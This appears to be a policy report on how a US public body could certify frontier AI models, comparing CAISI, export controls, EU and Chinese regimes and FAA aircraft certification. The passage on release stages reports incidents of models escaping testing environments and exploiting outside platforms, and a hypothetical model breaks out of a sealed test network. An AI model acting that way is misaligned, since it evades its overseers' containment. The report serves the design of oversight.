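# Designing a public body to certify frontier AI models: appointment, powers and terms of office

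## What would it mean to certify a frontier AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on very large amounts of text and other data, then sell access to them for writing, programming, research and, increasingly, long tasks that a model carries out with little supervision. Certification is a formal finding by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a stated standard. In most countries, nobody may sell a new airliner or medicine until a public authority has made such a finding and given permission. No American statute sets a comparable rule for frontier models.

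Congress may soon create a certifier, meaning a public body with legal authority to certify or approve frontier models. In the first week of December 2026, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious proposals: the FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. None has passed, and on 4 December the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus on which core ideas could reach a final law. Unpassed bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to start again in the next one, where Democrats hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy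 Roundup*. In the meantime, the White House relies on a voluntary accord with the companies. The state laws that Tam reviews in *United States* require safety plans, incident reports and, in Illinois from 2028, yearly audits. California has also enacted a law on private organisations that would assess models. Neither the accord nor these state laws create a certifier.

### From training to release

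A law on frontier models needs a test that a company can apply before anyone knows how capable its model will be, and legislators have mostly chosen computing power. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the July version of the Act covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetical steps), counting the original training run and any later substantial modification. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training such a model.

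Suppose a company, Aldgate, trains a model called Heron with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, just under the threshold for a frontier model. Six months later, it trains Heron further with another 0.2 × 10²⁶. If the extra training counts as a substantial modification, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and Heron is now a frontier model, although neither run would have crossed the threshold alone.

Computing power is only a proxy for capability, since a better training method could give a smaller model the same dangerous skills. The July bill would let the regulator raise the threshold by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower it, which would be needed as training methods improve. Some drafts add a revenue test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, would apply only to developers with gross revenue above $50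 million, whereas state laws reserve the revenue condition for "large" developers. The draft would not cover a laboratory with rich investors but no sales.

Heron's life has four stages, and a certifier could step in at any of them.

During training, a program adjusts Heron's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Aldgate saves copies along the way, and its staff test them. Its engineers then use Heron internally to write code and run experiments, perhaps on the model that will replace it. At this stage, Heron already has access to computers and often to the internet, though the public may not know it exists.

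Aldgate can release Heron in two ways. It may keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, in which case it can withdraw the model in an afternoon. Or it may publish the weights for anyone to download, after which no regulator can recall the copies. Finally, Heron may be modified through more training, new tools or looser safeguards. These changes can alter the behaviour that an examiner tested, even if the product name stays the same.

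Certifying models only at release would miss much of the danger. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A check at release would have come too late, because these models were still being tested. The expert recommendations that California's governor published in November therefore include independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly proposes risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model is used to help build its successor.

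The Great American AI Act defined "development" as "acts performed or directed by a developer prior to its deployment", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). So when Aldgate's engineers use Heron at work, whether they are developing it or deploying it depends on what "deployment" means.

### Registration, licensing, evaluation, audit, certification, approval

Public debate conflates these six acts, but they apply to different things (sometimes the company, sometimes the model) and have very different consequences. They would work as follows for Aldgate and Heron.

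| Act | What it decides | When | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering the developer | Whether Aldgate has told the government who it is and that it trains frontier models | When training starts | A fine for failing to file; Heron is unaffected |
| Licensing the developer | Whether Aldgate is fit to train or operate frontier models at all | Before training, with renewals | Aldgate may not build Heron or anything like it |
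| Evaluating the model | What Heron can do, and how it behaves under given conditions | At any stage, and again after changes | Nothing automatic: the result is a measurement |
| Auditing the safety plan | Whether Aldgate did what its plan promised | Usually once a year | A finding against Aldgate; Heron may stay on sale |
| Certifying the model | Whether this version of Heron meets a stated standard | Before internal use or release, and after major changes | No certificate; the law decides what follows |
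| Approving the release | Whether Aldgate may put Heron on the market | Before release | Heron stays off the market |

Suppose an evaluator runs Heron 100 times on a hard task inside a sealed test network, and Heron breaks out in three runs. The evaluation ends with that result, a 3% breakout rate. Certification also requires a standard written beforehand, say a rate of no more than 1% on that test, and a finding by an authorised body that the model meets it. Heron's rate is too high to meet that standard. An auditor could still give Aldgate a clean report, because Aldgate ran the test as promised. An official with power over release would still have to decide whether to allow any use of Heron. She might refuse outright, or let a few security firms use it under supervision.

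Existing arrangements stop at different points along this line. In November 2026 OpenAI said that staff of four outside organisations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". Several researchers told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the assessors' access was too narrow, and OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Wider access would improve the evaluation but would not make it certification, because the assessors have no agreed standard to judge a model against and no public authority behind their findings.

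Evaluation can be compulsory and still leave the release decision with the company. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) closely examines OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law and finds that it would mandate pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. CAISI could not stop the release, whatever it found. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic published a rival one under which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails.

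Khan observes that the yearly audit in OpenAI's proposal would test whether a laboratory complied with its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete. A company with a modest framework could therefore pass easily. The Great American AI Act took a broadly similar approach. IAPP's *A View from DC* describes it as relying entirely on private audits after training, with no agency veto over release.

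"Licensing" has the least settled meaning of these terms. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023. Hashim and colleagues call the MONITOR Act a licensing regime because a developer would need approval before releasing a model. In this report's terms, that is approval regulation, a rule that nobody may sell or use a product until a regulator approves it. The July FRONTIER Act would instead license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that would assess the developers. A licence for Aldgate itself would provide some evidence about its staff, security and record, but little about whether Heron is safe.

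A government can also permit a model without making any finding about it, in which case the model is approved but not certified. In 2026 the Trump administration placed export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 model and later lifted them. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* criticizes officials for not explaining the decision or saying what had changed to make the model safe. The Cato Institute, which usually opposes new regulation, likewise contrasts this informal process with a known procedure in which a company can work through requirements set in advance. Customers learned that they could have the model, but they were given no information about its safety that they could rely on.

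The table leaves out emergency orders, which suspend or restrict a product at once, before the full procedure has run. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes such authority as a way to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Under a system of emergency orders alone, Aldgate may release Heron unless an order blocks it in time, whereas under approval regulation it must wait for approval.

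### What a legislature has to decide

A statute that creates a certifier has to settle, or leave to someone else, at least eight questions: whether one person or a commission decides, who appoints the decision-makers, how long they serve and whether they can be reappointed, on what grounds they can be removed, what powers the body has, which work it may delegate, who funds the body, and who hears appeals.

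A single head can decide quickly, and everyone knows whom to blame. A commission is slower and occasionally deadlocks, but it makes it harder for one appointment to reverse a policy. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set up a Board of Frontier Models, according to *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), a paper for the state legislature. The federal drafts of mid-2026 would instead put individuals in charge. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint both the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary for AI Security and the director of CAISI under the Great American AI Act, as DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes. The usual alternative for senior American posts is nomination by the President and confirmation by the Senate, which gives the legislature a say but can leave a post empty for months.

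A fixed term protects the head of the body only if the grounds for dismissal are limited. If the President can dismiss the head on any day for any reason, a five-year term sets only the latest date of departure. Removal protection is a rule that allows dismissal only for stated causes, such as neglect of duty. Even with that protection, an official who hopes for a second term still has a reason to please whoever grants it, and the reason grows stronger as the first term runs out. A ban on renewal removes this incentive, but it also forces out experienced officials in a field where few people have experience.

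The agency would get its powers through legislative delegation, in which the legislature authorizes an agency to make rules or decisions. That authority can be specific or broad. Congress could write Heron's 1% limit into the statute, where it would soon be out of date, or tell the agency to keep models "acceptably safe" and let officials choose the number. The July FRONTIER Act falls between these. Its benchmark for the private assessors is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements by rule within 180 days.

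Whether government or private organisations should do the testing is already in dispute. The sponsors of the Great American AI Act argued in the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator" and can use the same technology as the laboratories. Khan doubts that this holds at the present scale. With roughly five frontier laboratories to examine, she thinks a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry that must first be built from nothing. The small number of laboratories also complicates funding. Fees from applicants would grow with the workload and spare the certifier a yearly fight over its budget, but an office funded by five companies would depend heavily on each of them. Money from Congress would avoid that dependence but expose the office to cuts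 by politicians who dislike its decisions.

Appeals need care because a developer has an easier case to make in court than people worried about its model. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a developer facing an emergency order could ask for a quick hearing, at which the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Aldgate can show a judge exactly what a ban on Heron costs it, while people who fear that Heron is dangerous can show only a risk. Unless the statute gives them a way to challenge an approval, the courts will mainly review the certifier's decisions against developers.

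### Two ways to be wrong

However a legislature settles these matters, the certifier will sometimes make mistakes, either by approving a dangerous model or by delaying a safe one.

Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence so far, that Heron is dangerous. Let *A* be the harm from approving it if it is dangerous, and *D* the loss from delaying it if it is safe. Approval has the lower expected loss when *p* × *A* is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently when *p* is below *D* / (*A* + *D*). Suppose the harm is $1 billion, the property damage threshold for catastrophe in the July FRONTIER Act, and the loss from delay is $100 million, an invented figure. The certifier should then approve Heron if the probability that it is dangerous is under about 9%.

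Now suppose that the official who signs takes the full blame for a disaster but bears only a tenth of the harm from delay. Her personal threshold falls to about 1%. Even if she is neither lazy nor timid, she will hold back models with a risk between 1% and 9%, which the public would be better off having.

The blame is lopsided because harm from approving a model is easier to trace than harm from delaying it. If Heron helps someone shut down a hospital network, a congressional committee will ask about the date, the victims and who signed the approval. If Heron waits six months for certification, some hospital may suffer a break-in that Heron would have helped its engineers prevent, but nobody will ever know which one.

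The imbalance is probably milder for AI than this suggests. Developers are few, rich and well connected, and they will tell officials in Washington what a delay costs them, though they will report their own losses and not the hospital's. Rival models also make delay easier to see. Third Way objected to the restrictions on Fable 5 partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and met a very different response. Approval errors can also be hard to identify, since an attacker may have used several models, any of which might have been enough.

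Delay does not always improve safety. If the law covers only release, Aldgate can keep using Heron internally while the public waits, and the risks of internal use continue. Some approvals are also easier to undo than others. A mistaken approval of a model on Aldgate's own servers can be reversed by ordering Aldgate to switch it off, so *A* is smaller than it would be for published weights. A sensible certifier would therefore ask for stronger evidence before approving the release of weights.

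Besides approving or refusing a model, a certifier can test it for longer, which is the most common response to doubt. Longer testing helps if the extra tests would change *p* by enough to matter, but the harm from delay grows every week. Legislators who worry about slow agencies like deadlines, but a deadline needs a rule for what happens when it passes. Under OpenAI's June proposal, Khan notes, a developer could release its model if CAISI had not finished in time, so an understaffed office would let dangerous models through by default. If a missed deadline instead meant refusal, the same shortage of staff would keep safe models off the market.

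## Which public bodies can already test or block a frontier model?

CAISI, the office that would run the compulsory tests in OpenAI's proposal, already tests frontier models, but only with the developers' consent. It cannot stop a release. CAISI is a small part of the Commerce Department, which used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline in June 2026. The European Commission has had the power to restrict or withdraw models since August. Chinese officials can keep a chatbot from the public until it passes their assessment.

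| Body | Legal basis | Who chooses its head | Is testing compulsory? | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | No statute of its own | Commerce Secretary, in practice with the White House | No | No |
| Commerce Department, through export controls (US) | Export control law | President, with Senate consent | No | Yes, by cutting off foreign users |
| Office for the RAISE Act (New York) | State statute | Part of a department whose head the governor appoints | No | No |
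| AI Security Institute (UK) | No statute of its own | The government department it belongs to | No | No |
| AI Office (EU) | AI Act of 2024 | European Commission | Yes, if the Commission demands it | No prior approval, but it can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Measures of 2023 | Communist Party leadership | Yes, for services open to the public | Yes |

### Testing by consent

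CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory. It is now officially named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among the center's duties unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Another listed duty is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

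CAISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which is valuable because a model with its safeguards on may refuse to help with an attack it is able to carry out. But if Aldgate declines to sign, CAISI has no right to test Heron. If Aldgate signs and Heron does badly, CAISI can tell Aldgate and other agencies, but none of them has to act.

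Congress gives the office $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. A House bill would raise the figure to $20 million.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer links the decision partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. In November, the Associated Press found that CAISI still had no permanent leader. No statute sets a term for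 the post or limits the grounds for dismissal, so the White House broke no rule by removing Burns.

Since then, CAISI has moved closer to the White House. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to work under them, according to The Information, as cited in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that CAISI's findings will be softened to suit politicians or the industry, while others expect it to gain prominence and perhaps money. Both could happen. Test results would reach decision-makers sooner, but outsiders would have less reason to trust them.

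Outsiders also see less of CAISI's work than they used to. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, and the Associated Press also reported in November that CAISI was not publishing them. Some may still have been published, since NIST's website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June.

The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work with far more money. Transformer reports that it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The Associated Press puts the funding ratio at eight to one, but leaves out the American loan. Both ratios imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This is an imperfect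 measure of quality, because CAISI may share its findings privately.

The institute sits inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory powers. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer attributes the institute's influence across government to such links and to its work with the National Cyber Security Centre. But the institute cannot compel anyone, so Aldgate could refuse it access to Heron, or release Heron the day after a bad result.

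### An order without licences, and a ban ten days later

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusual hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days.

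Under the order, those 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", organisations that get early access to strengthen their defences. The public might wait considerably longer. News reports have blurred this timing. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) places the 30 days before public release.

The order is narrower than the bills in Congress because it covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a biological weapon but had only mediocre hacking ability would fall outside it. The text does not mention CAISI, and the Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through NIST's director. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short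 to find the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a national security concern that it did not disclose. The concern was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for a group of trusted partners, and on 30 June the department lifted the remaining controls. The fullest public account is in a letter that five Democratic senators sent to the administration in August, published by Senator Schiff's office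 (2026).

Export controls are a poor substitute for a power to block models. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even if it happens in the United States. The June order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, perhaps including people who could have repaired the weakness. It did not cover American users, who lost access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from everyone else. If Aldgate checked passports when customers signed up, it could obey the same order and keep selling Heron to Americans, including any who meant to misuse it.

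The government's own testers also had little to do with the decision. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. But Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest for influence among people close to the President, including the former AI adviser David Sacks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

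### Voluntary, or licensing in practice?

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. He concedes that no single step creates a licensing regime, but bases his case on the sequence of events. The administration promised in the order not to require permission, and ten days later it forced two models off the market. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

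In Conner's view, OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and knew what might happen if it refused. The government was thus doing what a licensing authority does by setting the standards, choosing who got early access and deciding when the public could use a model.

By contrast, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and protect infrastructure. JURIST reports that the White House has also contrasted its approach with President Biden's, which it calls top-down, and says that it works "hand-in-hand with American industry". The order's text supports this description, since it imposes no penalty on companies that stay out. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat, criticized the order for still allowing companies to release powerful models.

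The dispute is about whether a developer can say no and release its model anyway. The GPT-5.6 episode is good evidence that OpenAI did not feel free to, but weaker evidence of a general rule, since it is one case and OpenAI may have had its own reasons for caution or for wanting political allies in Washington. The Anthropic episode does not quite fit Conner's claim that the administration punishes companies for failing to comply with its requests. The voluntary framework did not exist until August, and according to the senators, the reason for the ban was a security weakness, not a refusal to cooperate. Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

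The episodes look more like approval regulation than licensing because the government acted on particular models, but most of the usual parts of an approval process are missing. Aldgate could not look up what evidence to submit for Heron, how long a decision would take or what would count as a pass. The five senators asked for these missing parts: public standards, the names of the responsible officials, notice to the company, a chance to present technical evidence, time limits and an appeal. They also asked how the administration would tell an isolated jailbreak from a capability too dangerous to release.

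The framework that the order required may contain much of the answer. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but has not published it. In September, a coalition of organisations asked for its release, arguing that Congress needs to see it while writing its own rules (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed some of what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to the British institute, which depends on American companies for access to most of the models it tests.

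Secrecy makes abuse easier. Conner imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and withholding it from the Democrats. He has no evidence that anyone has tried this, but published criteria would make it harder to do unnoticed. He proposes that Congress let the President temporarily restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

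### The September accord

In late September, six companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding (iDNES.cz, *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, 2026), but it creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

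On 3 December, officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and the White House issued a statement with dates, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and to announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each company's board "will aim to" have met by then to review compliance.

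Under the timetable, an auditor who starts work on 1 January may have no minimum standards to check a company against for a month, and those standards will be internal. The accord gives CAISI no evident role. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press. The two voluntary schemes cover different sets of companies. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but has not signed the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the five companies whose testing agreements CAISI has announced.

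Trump created a Super Intelligence Force in October, shortly after the accord, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge without a Senate vote on the new role. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also joined. The Force's stated task is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI, not to test or approve models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told the Associated Press that such appointments turn model safety into a national security matter, decided with discretion and in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Other agencies are more likely to respond to an intelligence chief than to CAISI.

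### Powers that come from a statute

New York is setting up an office with modest statutory powers under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, whose superintendent the governor appoints with the state Senate's consent. It will assess large developers and report on them each year, but it will not run compulsory tests of its own and cannot keep a model off the market. Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small sums for a developer with billions in revenue.

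The European Union's AI Act goes further by putting special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. Heron's first training run used 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations, so the model would have passed the EU threshold during that run, and Aldgate would then have had two weeks to notify the European Commission. The AI Act requires Aldgate itself to evaluate Heron, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

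The AI Office, which supervises these duties, is part of the Commission, the EU's executive, rather than an independent agency. The Commission funds it, appoints its director and legally holds its powers. The first director, Lucilla Sioli, is a career Commission official. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, although many work on matters other than frontier models. Its tasks include promoting European AI as well as policing it. Transformer describes a similar tension in Washington, where the Commerce Department's mission of economic growth can conflict with CAISI's concern with safety.

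Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on these models. It can first demand documents. If they are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so. It can require access to the model for this, including its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before using these powers, the AI Office may open a dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make any promises the company offers binding.

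If a developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Aldgate had a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. Aldgate could challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. However, the Act does not require Aldgate to get permission before releasing Heron, so the Commission would normally be trying to remove a model that people already use. That would be futile if Aldgate had published the weights.

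Under measures in force since August 2023, a company in China must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. The Administration is both a government agency and an office of the Communist Party, and the party's leadership chooses its director. The company sends its documents to a provincial office, which reviews them and tests the service before passing the case to Beijing. The Chinese term for the process means "filing", but officials can ask for changes or withhold the registration number, so, as in Washington, they have more power than the formal name suggests. The Administration had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, up from 302 three months earlier, and the number has risen since.

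China has published what it tests for, unlike the American government. A 2024 technical standard, later the basis of a national one, lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and infringement of privacy or copyright. A company must check its training data and write at least 2,000 test questions. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a random sample of 1,000. It must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and at most 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a chatbot that refuses everything would fail.

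China's arrangement comes closest to certification as defined earlier, because an authorised body checks each service against a written standard. But the standard mostly covers what chatbots tell the public. None of its 31 risks concerns a model's ability to break into computer networks, so Heron could pass even if it escaped from its test network in three runs out of 100. A company that uses a model only internally does not have to file at all.

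## How do aviation agencies certify an aircraft, and who holds the authority?

Before an airliner can carry passengers, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), an agency within the US Department of Transportation, issues separate certificates for the design, the factory and each aircraft built there. The Boeing 787, a long-haul jet, is a useful example because it went through the whole process and later needed an urgent repair.

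### From a drawing to an airliner

Boeing applied for approval of the 787's design on 28 March 2003. At that stage, the eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, a set of federal regulations, requires only a form, a drawing of the aircraft from three sides and some preliminary data.

An aircraft must generally meet the safety rules in force on the day its manufacturer applies for a certificate. Those rules, plus any that the FAA writes specially for the aircraft, make up the "certification basis". An application for an airliner lasts five years, unless the FAA agrees at the start that the project needs longer. A manufacturer that overruns can get an extension, but its aircraft must then meet the rules in force on a date no more than five years before the certificate is issued.

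The company then writes a plan for each rule, stating whether it will show compliance by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. According to the FAA's *How it Works* (2026), which divides the process into seven phases, the agency evaluates these plans and settles the acceptance criteria before the main testing phase. Settling the criteria first helps avoid disputes over what a result means.

The company does most of the testing itself. It must allow the FAA to make any test the agency considers necessary, and it may not alter the aircraft between its own demonstration and the FAA's. If the company's test pilot is unwilling to make a required flight, the tests must stop until the company corrects the problem. An airliner with a new type of jet engine has to fly at least 300 hours just to show that its equipment works reliably. The 787 flew 4,645 hours of tests and required more than 200,000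 hours of work by FAA experts, according to Siemens, which sells engineering software to manufacturers. Those expert hours equal roughly a year's work for 100 people, and they exclude the time of Boeing employees who made some findings on the FAA's behalf.

In August 2011 the FAA issued the type certificate, which approves the design. The process took eight years, within the five to nine years that the FAA says a new type takes. The FAA says a revision of an existing type takes three to five years.

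Congress set the test for this certificate in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*. The FAA "shall issue" it if the agency finds that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the agency's standards. The regulations also prohibit any feature that makes the aircraft unsafe, so the FAA can refuse a design that meets every specific rule. But a company whose aircraft passes is entitled to its certificate, and officials have no general discretion to withhold it. OpenAI had no such entitlement when it waited for the administration to clear GPT-5.6.

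The FAA issues a production certificate to a manufacturer after auditing its quality controls and finding that the aircraft it builds will match the approved design. Each aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which states that it matches the design and is in a condition to fly safely. A manufacturer that knowingly presents a nonconforming aircraft for this certificate faces a penalty of up to $1 million per aircraft.

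The type certificate does not expire, and the manufacturer has continuing obligations for as long as it holds the certificate. It must report certain failures, such as an engine failure or a fire caused by faulty equipment, within 24 hours of determining that they occurred. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same design may share, it issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or restrict all of them. In an emergency, the FAA can use a directive to ground them immediately.

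### Features that nobody wrote a rule for

The 787 used large rechargeable lithium-ion batteries, which the rules for airliners did not adequately cover. Those rules dated from 1965, with additions in 1977 and 1978 after nickel-cadmium batteries caught fire in small aircraft. Lithium-ion batteries can fail differently. Overcharging one can start a reaction that produces its own heat and spreads, and some contain a flammable liquid.

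In such a case the FAA writes extra requirements for that design, called special conditions, which must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. It proposed special conditions for the 787's batteries in April 2007, took comments and published the final version in October as *Special Conditions* (2007). One of the nine conditions required a design that precluded "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". The Air Line Pilots Association, a union, wanted crews to have a way to put out a battery fire. The FAA replied that the conditions were meant to prevent such fires, and it left the text unchanged.

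The FAA can make an equivalent level of safety finding when a rule exists but the design does not follow it exactly. For example, when a rule prescribes one way of protecting a fuel line and the manufacturer uses another, the FAA can accept the substitute if other features make up for the departure. The FAA and the manufacturer usually work out such questions in issue papers, which record the problem, each side's position and the eventual decision. An issue paper creates no new rule, but it keeps the same argument from starting again later with different engineers.

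On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a Boeing 787 parked at Boston, and nine days later another began to smoke during a flight in Japan, forcing an emergency landing. The FAA grounded the American 787s that day with an emergency airworthiness directive, and other countries grounded theirs. The aircraft returned to service in the spring with redesigned batteries in steel enclosures. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, later found that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a battery cell, and that the FAA had not noticed the omission.

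The FAA had identified the right danger more than five years earlier and had written a requirement against it, but the evidence that the design met the requirement was weak. An AI certifier could make the same mistake if it wrote "Heron must not escape from its test network" and then accepted a test that was too easy.

Special conditions are meant to fill gaps in the FAA's standards, but some of those gaps have lasted for years. In 2026 the FAA issued *Special Conditions* for lithium batteries that Honeywell was fitting to the Boeing 757. This document is number 889 in the airliner series, and the equivalent one for the 787, from 2007, was number 359. If the FAA numbers them consecutively, it has issued about 28 a year since then. Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process* reports that the agency wants to modernize its standards so that fewer aircraft need special conditions,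 exemptions or equivalent safety findings.

### Who can overrule the FAA?

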